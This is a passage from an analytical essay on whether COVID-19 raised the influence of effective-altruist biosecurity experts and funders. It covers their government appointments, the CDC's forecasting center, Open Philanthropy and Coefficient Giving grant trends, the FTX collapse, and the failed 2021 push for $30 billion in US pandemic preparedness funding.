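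She was a government insider before the pandemic, rather than an outsider whom events proved right. After three years at the Defense Department, she held the same post under President Obama. NTI hired her from the White House, and she returned to her old job in 2021. The pandemic made the office urgent for Biden's first day, and without COVID-19 it would probably have had a smaller staff and less attention. But a Democratic president might well have reopened an Obama-era office anyway, and its former head was the obvious person to ask.

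Cameron left in the spring of 2022, and the White House replaced her with Raj Panjabi. He was then running the government's malaria program, according to The Hill's *Top health official to depart White House*. The White House evidently did not think the job required a specialist in worst-case scenarios.

### The forecasting center

The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics is better evidence of influence than any of these appointments, because it began as a specific proposal that EA money had helped to develop. On March 24, 2020, *Modernizing and Expanding Outbreak Science to Support Better Decision Making* (Rivers, Martin and colleagues, 2020) called for a national center to forecast infectious disease. The team, which included Inglesby, worked at CHS, and Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

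Rivers and her colleagues had interviewed about 25 modelers and officials before the pandemic. The federal government had only a few small teams that could model an outbreak, and the CDC's main unit had nine scientists. In a crisis, officials turned to university researchers, who mostly worked for free and often got the job through personal contacts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had once paid a network of university teams on condition that they help in emergencies. It dropped that part of the program in 2017, and many of the officials interviewed had not noticed. Rivers and her colleagues considered reviving the network or sending young modelers on two-year placements in health agencies, but they mainly recommended creating a permanent institution similar to the National Weather Service.

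Rivers proposed the idea to a House spending panel on May 6, 2020. She also argued for it in *Foreign Affairs* with Dylan George, a vice president at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm with ties to the intelligence agencies. Both then helped Biden's transition team prepare its COVID-19 policies. The plan for a center appeared on page 115 of the new administration's strategy, and the White House announced it on Biden's first full day in office. In April 2021, the moderator of a Columbia University seminar credited Rivers and George with much of the center's design (ISERP, *Advance Warning Systems and Forecasting Outbreaks*, 2021).

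Rivers told the seminar that Congress had given the CDC $500 million for the center and for modernizing public health data. The center's initial share was $200 million, according to Johnson (2022), in *CDC launches new forecasting center for future pandemics*. That is more than four times the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to CHS and NTI. The CDC (2021) announced the center's leaders in August 2021. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, was to direct the science and George the operations. Rivers became associate director, and Rebecca Kahn, also from Harvard, became senior scientist. The center had already awarded $21 million to universities when it opened on April 19, 2022.

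COVID-19 almost certainly led to the center's creation. People in Washington had discussed such a center since the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the idea came back with every large outbreak, according to an early-2021 article that the speakers' bureau WWSG reposted. Rivers and George had sat on a White House task force about it roughly ten years earlier, after the much milder 2009 influenza pandemic, when officials had received conflicting advice based on competing models.

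The effective altruists' role is less certain. My best guess is that their grant improved the plan and perhaps brought it forward a little. They had paid for a detailed proposal that was nearly finished when the pandemic began, and its lead author, Rivers, then helped Biden's team and got a job carrying it out. This is an unusually clear path from grant to policy. But Rivers had wanted the center long before Open Philanthropy sponsored her report. George had wanted it for just as long, had served in Obama's White House, and got a more senior post than she did, so he could probably have taken the plan to Biden without her.

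The center also does little about the dangers that EA donors had ranked highest. Forecasting can help with any outbreak once it has begun, including an attack, but it does nothing to stop someone from making a germ. The government had adopted a part of Open Philanthropy's agenda that ordinary public health experts shared.

### Jason Matheny

Of the five, Matheny had by far the closest ties to existential-risk research. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Biosecurity, as CHS was then called. He then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the American intelligence agencies. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, a think tank that works largely on AI and national security, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder. From 2021 he led White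 House policy on technology and national security, holding positions at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large research organization that advises the government (RAND, *Jason Matheny*).

The pandemic probably had little to do with his appointment. He had already run a government agency, and Congress had put him on a national commission on AI in 2018. His think tank studied the same subjects he later handled at the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy helped draw up plans for pandemic preparedness in 2021, and with his background he may have contributed to them. But someone with his résumé would have been a natural choice for the technology job even without COVID-19.

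COVID-19 could also have helped him by costing Trump the 2020 election, in which case it contributed to every appointment Biden made. But that would have benefited any well-qualified Democrat or civil servant, whether or not they had warned about a pandemic.

Matheny's move to RAND may have mattered more for existential-risk research than his time in the White House. A year after he took over, when he spoke to Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue. He said that staff working on AI and biosecurity felt an urgency like that of RAND's early researchers, some of whom had turned down pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war. For some jobs, interviewers now asked applicants how they thought about compassion for future generations, a question that would suit an EA organization. RAND researchers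 later assessed global catastrophic risks for the government. Matheny brought existential risk into a mainstream institution, but he did so through a career in intelligence and technology.

### What lasted

By July 2022, two and a half years before Biden's term ended, Inglesby, Cameron and Matheny had all left the administration. Inglesby was back at Johns Hopkins by May 13, about 15 months after he joined the health department. Cameron had moved to Brown's school of public health by early June. Rivers later returned to Johns Hopkins too. Some of the appointments were temporary from the start. Lipsitch, for example, kept a part-time post at Harvard while he directed the forecasting center's science, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Rebecca Kahn to help establish new CDC center* (2021).

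Experts who came in for the emergency normally served only briefly, and their early departures do not show that anyone pushed them out. Jha spent 14 months at the White House before he too returned to his university, according to Brown University's *After leading federal COVID-19 response, Dr. Ashish Jha to resume role* (2023). Panjabi left in August 2023. Still, people who hoped for long-term influence needed allies who would stay, or institutions that could survive a change of president.

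Cameron's rebuilt office depended on the president's wishes, as its history under Trump had already shown. The forecasting center lasted better, and in October 2026 it was still estimating whether COVID-19, influenza and the common respiratory virus RSV were spreading or receding in each part of the country. Its estimates are based on how many people each infected person goes on to infect; a number above one means that an epidemic is growing. That month the CDC also launched a website with more local forecasts. The agency said that its new method identifies a state's peak two to three weeks sooner than earlier methods, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026).

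In November 2026 the CDC funded a new influenza forecasting center at the University of Texas (Yarbrough 2026, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*). The agency had already announced two university centers for influenza forecasting in 2019, before COVID-19, which weakens the new center as evidence of a lasting change. But forecasting survived at the CDC even though the agency had lost more than 3,000 employees, over a quarter of its workforce, since Trump's return. It may have survived because it is useful every winter, whereas a program that dealt only with catastrophes would have had fewer results to show.

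### The critics of lockdowns

The pandemic changed Jay Bhattacharya's career far more than that of anyone in the EA network. In 2020 he was a professor of medicine at Stanford who had never held a senior government post. That October he co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which argued that governments should protect the old and the sick while letting everyone else live normally and build up immunity. Most public health leaders rejected it. Trump made him director of the NIH in 2025, and by July 2026 he was also acting director of the CDC.

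It is hard to imagine any president choosing him for these jobs without his stand on COVID-19. He was still fighting over it in office, and in July 2026 he accused Anthony Fauci of abusing his power during the pandemic, according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026). Inglesby and Cameron could easily have had similar careers without the pandemic.

The accuracy of their warnings does not explain the difference. Bhattacharya argued early in 2020 that the virus was probably much less deadly than officials feared, and it went on to kill more than a million Americans. His defenders would answer that his main point was the harm done by lockdowns and school closures, and many people who disagreed with him in 2020 have since moved somewhat toward his view. Either way, he had taken one side of a bitter public argument, and voters who distrusted public health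 experts later helped elect a president who agreed with him. CHS and NTI had spent years trying to keep preparedness out of party politics. That made them acceptable to many officials, but neither party owed them for political support.

As of November 2026, Bhattacharya still ran the NIH but did not have full control of it. In September he refused Trump's order to cut Harvard's research grants. Trump was also planning a board of political appointees that would have to approve grants unanimously, according to The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Director Bhattacharya Refuses Trump Demand to Cut Harvard Funding, Politico Reports* (2026).

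None of the five people from the EA network held the other main health posts, which had gone to doctors with long experience in or around government. Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general and senior Coast Guard official, took over the CDC after the Senate confirmed her by 51 votes to 44 on August 5. She was Trump's third nominee for the job in 18 months. The Senate had never voted on the first, and the administration had fired the second within a month of her confirmation, according to the Associated Press's *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). On November 16 Bhattacharya appointed John Powers to run Fauci's old institute, which has a yearly budget of $6.56 billion. Powers is a physician who had worked there since 1999 (Newsroom America's *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID* (2026)).

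## Whether donors gave more after the pandemic

A new donor could have helped these groups more than a few temporary government jobs, and some people expected many new donors. SoGive, a British group that analyzes charities, predicted in 2020 that COVID-19 would bring money into work on existential biological risks. It expected this to make the field more crowded, which would make SoGive less likely to recommend it.

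To check, SoGive asked five organizations for interviews: CHS, NTI, the Cambridge and Oxford institutes, and a biosecurity group at Stanford. All but the Oxford institute agreed, and SoGive interviewed one senior person at each of the other four between June 23 and August 4, 2020. The rush had not appeared. Anita Cicero of CHS had seen a modest rise in donors who wanted to help with COVID-19, mostly effective altruists, and was unsure their interest would last. Catherine Rhodes of the Cambridge institute had seen little change, though a few funders were thinking more about existential biological risks. Megan Palmer at Stanford had noticed no increase, but her team had tried not to look opportunistic and had been busy advising politicians. Joan Rohlfing of NTI mentioned large pledges from Bill Gates and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, but worried that donors would think only about natural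 outbreaks.

SoGive changed its mind and concluded that the field was, if anything, slightly more attractive to donors than before. Four interviews are weak evidence for this. People who raise money for a cause have a reason to call it neglected, and in the summer of 2020 most foundations had barely had time to set up new programs. The conversations were informal, and the interviewees could review the notes before SoGive published them. Cicero's detail is the most useful because it suggests that the first donors to respond already agreed with her center's main funder.

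Palmer also said that people prepare too narrowly for whatever has just happened, so COVID-19 might lead to more spending on natural disease and less attention to attacks and accidents. Cicero expected the world to learn from COVID-19 and handle later outbreaks better. Rhodes was less hopeful. She thought the opportunity for change might last three to five years, and put the probability of doing better next time at about 20%.

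### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy had been in the field since 2015 and was the donor most likely to respond. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* says COVID-19 "strengthened our resolve" to prevent something worse. During the emergency it added some modest grants, including $500,000 to NTI for COVID-19 work, which could include an online guide for local officials. The Oxford forecasters had said they needed at most that amount for the warning system they never built. Open Philanthropy also paid $1.3 million for a Berkeley study that tracked infections in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Research on Rapid COVID-19 Serology Testing*. It filed that grant under scientific research, so the grant isn't counted in totals for its biosecurity program.

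These sums were small for a funder that recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020, as Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, reported. The longer record has to be pieced together from different counts:

| Period | Biosecurity | AI safety | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $41 million | $40 million | Estimate for all EA donors |
| 2015 to February 2024 | $191 million | not compared | Open Philanthropy's public grants database |
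| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own totals |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's own totals |
| 2026 | over $150 million so far | on track for over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's own totals |

The totals for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which appeared after August 2026.

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity giving looks roughly level from just before the pandemic until four years after it. Of the $191 million in the database by February 2024, about $44 million went to the four large grants that CHS and NTI won before COVID-19. That leaves $147 million for the next four years, or about $37 million a year, and the real average must have been lower because Open Philanthropy had made other biosecurity grants before 2020, including its support for the Clade X and Event 201 exercises.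 EA donors as a whole gave about $41 million in 2019, but that year was probably unusually high because CHS received a three-year award. By 2024, Open Philanthropy was giving $30 million a year.

Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* found much the same in Open Philanthropy's grants. AI giving had risen, while giving to other catastrophic risks was about the same as in roughly the previous five years.

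The recorded biosecurity total was flat after 2020, then more than doubled in 2025 and again in 2026. In less than three years Coefficient Giving committed at least $245 million, more than the database shows for the previous nine years. Part of that difference may be due to incomplete records for the earlier years. Open Philanthropy published some grants late and others not at all, and by one estimate its database was missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. But the missing grants would have to be very large for giving to have surged between 2020 and 2025.

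AI is a useful comparison because no disaster like COVID-19 drew donors to it. EA donors gave about equally to AI and biosecurity in 2019, but in 2024 Open Philanthropy gave more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have raised AI safety budgets more than COVID-19 raised biosecurity budgets. Open Philanthropy's two programs then grew at nearly the same rate from 2024 to 2025, which suggests that something other than the pandemic was driving both.

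Within biosecurity, the money also moved to newer recipients. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* lists ten awards from September 2024 to March 2025, totaling about $23 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The largest award, $6.5 million, went to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, for fellowships and policy work. SecureBio, which develops defenses against engineered pandemics, received $7.4 million in two grants, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials, received $4.6 million. Neither CHS nor NTI was on the list. CHS, the Johns Hopkins center, appears once in a longer list of 25 Open Philanthropy biosecurity grants, with $86,981 for a scholars' program. Older grants may still have been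 paying for its work, and the lists may be incomplete, but nothing in them suggests that the center's main EA donor rewarded it with increasingly large grants for having been right.

### A billion dollars, mostly for other things

Other foundations might have responded more strongly than Open Philanthropy. In early 2024 a researcher working under contract for it tried to estimate how much all philanthropists spend on biosecurity, and arrived at about $1 billion a year. The four largest funders accounted for most of it:

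| Funder | Estimated biosecurity spending per year |
|---|---|
| Wellcome | $370 million |
| Gates Foundation | $330 million |
| CEPI | $180 million |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $110 million |

Open Philanthropy ranked somewhere between fourth and eighth.

The researcher made this rough estimate in about 40 hours. They searched the web for about twenty topics, from vaccines to bioterrorism, together with words such as "grant" and "foundation", and found more than a hundred foundations. For each, they made a low and a high guess at its yearly spending on biosecurity, usually from annual reports and lists of grants, and took the midpoint. The low guesses added up to $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion. Some of the range is due to CEPI, which passes on money from the Gates Foundation and other donors, so a simple sum could count the same dollar twice.

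To divide the total by purpose, the researcher assumed that each large funder spent equally on every priority it listed. Most of the money went to disease surveillance, research on how germs cause illness, and vaccines. About 4% went to the priorities of people worried about GCBRs, such as preventing bioterrorism, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. EA donors also supplied about 4% of all biosecurity philanthropy.

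The reliability of the 4% figure depends on the assumption of equal spending. When the researcher tested the method on drug-resistant infections, it gave about $140 million a year, while an independent source gave $200 million to $230 million. The researcher was about 70% confident that the estimates were right to within a factor of two or three, and less confident after allowing for disagreements about what counts as biosecurity. Readers found other mistakes. One pointed out that the researcher had treated a five-year budget request as a single year's spending, so the American government's share of public biosecurity spending was closer to 25% than to the 90% first stated.

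A reader then asked how much of the philanthropy aimed specifically at GCBRs came from EA. The researcher guessed more than 80%, without much confidence. Outside EA's own organizations, almost all the groups doing this work were policy institutions such as CHS, NTI and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and Open Philanthropy funded all three.

That guess is the best available evidence on whether COVID-19 persuaded other donors to share effective altruists' particular worry. If it had, a search four years after the pandemic began should have found some of them. The search was quick and relied partly on EA's own vocabulary, so it could have missed a few. A foundation that funds faster vaccine development also helps protect against engineered germs, even if it never uses the term GCBR. But few other foundations seem to have adopted engineered biological catastrophe as a cause.

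### The donor who disappeared

For most of 2022, effective altruists had reason to think they had a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned for years to give away his fortune according to effective altruist principles. Forbes estimated his fortune at $24 billion in mid-2022. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* estimates that the wealth nominally available to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion, about half of which was his.

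Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, funded work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* added up the grants the fund had announced by that summer and found that biosecurity was the largest category, with $30 million, followed by AI with $20 million. Open Philanthropy's published biosecurity grants for roughly the first half of the year came to $14.4 million, of which $10 million was for regranting. The comparison is imperfect because Open Philanthropy's downloadable data kept only one label for grants that had two, which put at least one large AI grant in the wrong category. Even so, within months the fund had become one of the largest sources of money for preventing catastrophic pandemics.

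COVID-19 could explain why the Future Fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI, but not why Bankman-Fried was a donor at all. He was already an effective altruist before the pandemic, and his fortune came from a cryptocurrency boom. He and his brother also spent heavily on pandemic politics, separately from the fund.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or signed leases, relying on those promises. Groups that had received their money could still lose it, because administrators in an American bankruptcy can try to recover the company's past gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several other EA projects, later agreed to return about $27 million.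 The published totals count awards rather than payments, so it is unclear how much of the $30 million for biosecurity had reached its recipients, or how much of that they kept.

The FTX Foundation, which included the fund, had given away $160 million by September 2022, probably more than half of it to causes concerned with the long-term future. Biosecurity had gained a second large EA funder and lost it within a year. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* expresses doubt that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to assess all the projects that now needed a new donor.

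### Relying on one foundation

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, had criticized this dependence before the pandemic. She considered global catastrophes among the least likely biological risks, and thought Open Philanthropy was putting so much money into them that it might permanently change the field's thinking. She worried that experienced researchers would follow the money and neglect ordinary outbreaks, careless laboratories and state weapons programs, and that a few chosen organizations would gain outsized influence. She also worried that a private foundation answerable to no government was becoming a power in international biosecurity faster than scholars could study its effects.

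Lentzos based part of her argument on her long-held doubt that terrorists could make a biological weapon capable of mass killing, or would want to. She thinks synthetic biology is harder than it looks and that even experts struggle to make a germ more dangerous. If she is right, money for stopping lone attackers draws attention away from governments, which have far greater means.

Effective altruists who discussed her article replied that every source of money influences research, including governments, whose leaders think about the next election and are not accountable to future generations. They said that researchers who changed direction may have found Open Philanthropy's reasons convincing, and that if other biological risks were short of money, the remedy was to fund them too. One participant wanted to see an argument that GCBRs deserved less attention even after allowing for how many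 people they could kill, since even a very unlikely disaster can justify a lot of prevention.

These are fair points about whether Open Philanthropy's priorities were wise, but they do not resolve the worry about dependence. One of the effective altruists in the discussion became more convinced that a single funder could redirect a field after talking to biosecurity researchers. The researchers were glad to have the money but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which projects were easiest to fund.

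Lentzos's concern fits the handful of think tanks that work on catastrophic risks much better than it fits vaccine research or disease surveillance. EA donors supplied most of the private money for work on catastrophic risks, so they could easily redirect those think tanks. They could not redirect vaccine research or disease surveillance, because their money was only about 4% of philanthropy and far less of government spending. Even so, when Open Philanthropy made its first big grant to CHS, it accepted that the center would spend only about a third of its effort on catastrophic risks.

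The funder has since described these drawbacks itself, though for AI, in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. Officials judge policy groups partly by who funds them, so a conservative group, for example, benefits from having recognizably conservative donors, and some conservative groups were a poor fit for Good Ventures. The funder also admitted that it had been slow to expand technical work on AI safety, and was glad that a smaller fund had acted sooner. Biosecurity groups in Washington have the same needs, and they had fewer donors to ask after FTX collapsed.

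Existential-risk institutes did not all share in the money either. Some that had warned of a catastrophic pandemic were shrinking a few years after COVID-19, though the cause is unclear. A reader of Jacco's figures asked where the steady funding for risks other than AI was going, since the Cambridge institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had both shrunk. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. Jacco answered that the figures covered only Open Philanthropy and left out some smaller funders.

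### The money of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving faster in 2026. It says transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it wants organizations to be large enough to use the money well when an expected wave of new donors arrives. It applies the first reason mainly to AI, but its biosecurity program makes a similar case. In a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, it asked for ways to prevent or withstand engineered biological threats and warned that AI could make it easier for people to create new biological weapons. The announcement of its larger budgets does not mention COVID-19.

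Evidence about AI had made the old fear of engineered germs more concrete. In a survey that Coefficient Giving cites, biologists and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system could match top virologists on certain laboratory problems. Within months, AI systems had reached some of those abilities. Donors who had doubted that many people could ever make a dangerous virus now had a specific reason to reconsider, unrelated to how COVID-19 began.

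The new money also comes from the AI industry's growth. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the AI boom to soon produce a surge of philanthropy. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, made one of the largest pledges, $25 billion for medical research and protection against the risks of AI. Staff who grow rich from shares in AI companies are another likely source, though it is too early to tell how much of their money will go to biosecurity.

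Some of the increase in biosecurity funding came from growth in Coefficient Giving's overall budget and had no special connection to AI risk. In 2026, the funder was also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare.

COVID-19 could still have had a delayed effect. Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff limits how quickly it can expand more than a lack of money does, and some of the people now running biosecurity projects may have entered the field because of the pandemic. The funder's biosecurity plan also includes better respirators and buildings that protect occupants from germs, which are easier to explain to people who lived through 2020. But the plan is meant for engineered catastrophes, and the program has also worked on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognize.

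In 2017, Claire Zabel explained to effective altruists how Open Philanthropy ranked biological risks. By 2025, she was leading a team working on what to do if transformative AI came soon, while Andrew Snyder-Beattie still ran the biosecurity program. When Coefficient Giving announced its larger budgets, it praised both of them for having worked on these problems long before the rest of the world did.

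## The campaign for $30 billion of American preparedness money

The largest sum anyone in this network sought was $30 billion in public money. On March 31, 2021, President Biden asked Congress to spend it over four years to protect Americans from future pandemics, as part of a $2.3 trillion jobs plan. Spread evenly, that was $7.5 billion a year, several times what philanthropists worldwide spend on biosecurity. CHS lobbied for the money, as did Guarding Against Pandemics, a new group that effective altruists had founded to win this kind of public spending. By the end of the year, all of the proposed funding had fallen through.

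### What the money would have bought

The White House (2021) wanted a bigger national stockpile, faster development of tests and treatments, training for epidemic responders, safer laboratories, and domestic factories for drug ingredients. It also wanted scientists to take prototype vaccines through early human trials before any outbreak. One of its stated reasons was that dangerous germs had become easier to make and modify, which was the particular worry of effective altruists.

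In September, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) set out a fuller plan, which would cost $65.3 billion above existing spending over seven to ten years. Its main goal was to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognizing the threat. Manufacturers would produce enough doses for the United States by day 130 and for the world by day 200. The first COVID-19 vaccines had taken 314 days, which was a record.

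Vaccine makers moved that fast in 2020 because scientists had studied coronaviruses for nearly twenty years, since SARS, and already knew which protein to target. But 26 families of viruses infect humans, and most are less well understood or harder to control. Under the plan, researchers would choose at least one representative virus from each family, find its best targets, try dozens of candidate vaccines in animals and run small human trials. When a new virus appeared, they could start from their work on the closest relative they had studied. The factories would make other vaccines and drugs between pandemics, because the planners thought it unrealistic to keep idle plants ready for years.

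Vaccines, treatments and tests accounted for $41 billion, or 63% of the total. Another $3.1 billion was for better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which EA funders also like. Preventing laboratory accidents and deterring biological weapons accounted for $2 billion, about 3%. Beth Cameron, who had come to the White House from NTI, presented the plan to reporters on September 3 with Eric Lander, the president's science adviser. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), she implied that COVID-19 had been only a "moderate pandemic" and said the country would need more than this plan to counter bioterrorism and biological weapons.

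The White House also made an economic case for the plan. It estimated that COVID-19 had cost the United States $16 trillion, so a similar pandemic every twenty years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would cost less than $10 billion a year. This comparison overstates the plan's benefit, since a vaccine in 100 days would have prevented only part of the damage from COVID-19, but preventing even a small part would have saved many times the plan's cost.

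### Guarding Against Pandemics

Gabe Bankman-Fried founded Guarding Against Pandemics during the pandemic, after working as a trader at Jane Street, a Wall Street firm, and then as a congressional aide. His older brother Sam, the founder of FTX, was the group's main funder. Gabe told Harris, a writer for *The American Prospect*, that he approached donations as he had approached trading, by looking for good bets that other people had missed.

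Lobbying looked like such a bet because a government can spend far more on preparedness than private donors can. The people most worried about catastrophic pandemics had mostly written reports and run exercises, and had not lobbied systematically or backed candidates. Guarding Against Pandemics hired a Washington lobbying firm, met members of Congress, and paid for at least two six-figure rounds of advertising in 2021, one of them in key states while Congress was in recess. It also set up a political action committee (PAC) to donate to sympathetic politicians in both parties. The law limited each donor to giving the PAC $5,000 a year, so Sam's fortune was of little use there, and the group asked ordinary effective altruists to contribute.

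The brothers did not try to build a popular movement. Sam told Harris that people had not yet made pandemic preparedness part of their political identity, and he saw this as an advantage because Congress would deadlock if the issue became partisan. He wanted to make rapid disease control a routine budget item, so that the public would never again have to choose between health and freedom.

The $30 billion was less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion package that Democrats were preparing, so a few well-placed supporters might have been enough to keep it in the bill. The plan was reasonable for such a small item, but it relied on nobody needing to cut the bill.

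### From $30 billion to nothing

Democrats could put the money in either of two bills. One was an infrastructure bill they were negotiating with Republicans. The other was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Democrats had 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so they could pass it without Republicans, but only if all 50 agreed.

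None of the $30 billion was in the infrastructure bill, according to The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021), which relied on a *Washington Post* columnist's reporting. That bill became law in November 2021, so the advocates had missed the only one of the two that survived. Their hopes moved to reconciliation, where the sum kept changing:

| Date | Stage | Money for pandemic preparedness |
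|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's jobs plan | $30 billion |
| July 2021 | Democrats' draft, as reported | As little as $5 billion |
| September 3, 2021 | New White House request | At least $15 billion |
| September 27, 2021 | First House bill | $15.8 billion |
| November 2021 | Revised House bill | $3 billion |
| December 2021 | Senator Joe Manchin rejects the bill | Nothing |

The advocates saw early that the funding was at risk. In late June, CHS and 24 other organizations, including the Mayo Clinic, wrote to Congress supporting the full $30 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. Seven Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Dianne Feinstein, asked their leaders for at least that much, NY1 (2021) reported. After news of a cut to $5 billion emerged, Tom Frieden, CDC director under Obama, told The Hill that there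 would be no better moment in his lifetime to invest in public health.

For a few weeks in September, the campaign seemed to have recovered. The White House had halved its request, but the first House bill funded the reduced amount in full. Then Manchin, a conservative Democrat from West Virginia, objected to the package's cost, and his party cut it from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. According to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), preparedness money fell by 81% between the two versions, far more than the bill as a whole, while money for health departments, clinics and training doctors and nurses fell by 55%. Of the $3 billion left for preparedness, $1.4 billion was for public health laboratories and $300 million was for the FDA. The other $1.3 billion had to cover vaccines, treatments, supplies and factories.

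Anita Cicero of CHS said this last sum was too small for the work on vaccines, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. She feared the White House plan would become "a smart unfunded mandate." Guarding Against Pandemics asked for another $2.5 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal agency that helps companies develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. In December Manchin said he would not vote for the bill. Its successor, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed in August 2022 without the preparedness money.

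Congress did pass some smaller measures. Biden's COVID-19 relief law of March 2021 provided $10 billion for preparedness before most of this campaign took place. At the end of 2022 Congress enacted parts of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a permanent White House office for pandemics and required the Senate to confirm future directors of the CDC. These organizational changes came with little money. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024) quotes a preparedness official at the NIH, who called the September 2021 plan bold but said "it was not resourced." The administration had asked for another $20 billion over five years, but Congress had not provided it by January 2024. Congress had also let funding expire under the main preparedness law, which dates from 2006.

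The March 2024 spending package added $65 million for BARDA, $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for medical supply chains, according to Axios (2024). Together, these increases equaled about 1% of one year's share of Biden's original request. The same package took back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money.

### Why Congress dropped it

It matters which explanation of this failure is right, because some people have drawn large lessons from it. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, cites it in arguing about how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

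The most common explanation is that no voters demanded the money. Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) quotes a version of this argument by Eric Levitz of *New York* magazine. Levitz argued that the people with most to gain from preparedness are the victims of the next pandemic, who cannot organize because they do not know who they are. Retired people can organize, and their main lobby, AARP, would have made Democrats regret dropping their plan to add dental, hearing and vision care to Medicare, the health program for older Americans.

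A former senior official in the Biden administration reportedly agreed. The account is second-hand, from a participant in an online effective altruist discussion who had spoken to the unnamed official in the summer of 2022. The official, who had been one of the main contacts between the White House and Congress during the negotiations, said that the administration could not fight effectively for the money because representatives were not hearing about it from their constituents. The participant also recalled a talk in which Gabe Bankman-Fried said that Democratic leaders had looked for safe cuts by asking members of Congress for their top three issues, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness.

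Both accounts may be slightly off, since they depend on one person's memory, and an official whose side lost has a reason to blame the voters. But they fit the public record. One apparent counterexample is a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which 71% of voters, including 60% of Republicans, supported the $30 billion. Data for Progress was working with Guarding Against Pandemics, so the poll was not independent. Even if it was accurate, people can tell a pollster they favor something and never think of it again, and politicians worry much more about issues that could lose them votes.

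The evidence is mixed on whether the White House pressed hard enough. It did not answer when The Hill asked in July whether it still wanted the full $30 billion, and by September it was asking for half. That autumn it declined to say whether the smaller sum in the new bill was adequate. But it had published a detailed plan, and the president's science adviser, Lander, had told reporters that it wanted at least $15 billion. Lander said he was "very optimistic", and the first House bill shows that he had reason to be. More pressure might have saved a few billion dollars in October, but the president would have had to give up something else that his party wanted more.

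That competition explains most of the cut. Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the Senate Budget Committee, had argued for pandemic spending as early as 2005, but he did not sign a letter from 20 Democrats that asked for the $30 billion. His priority in 2021 was the new Medicare benefits. Ritchie Torres, the New York congressman who organized the letter, said that preparedness had fewer organized advocates than other causes and was less "sexy" than climate change. The lack of advocates made preparedness easier to cut when the bill could not fund everything.

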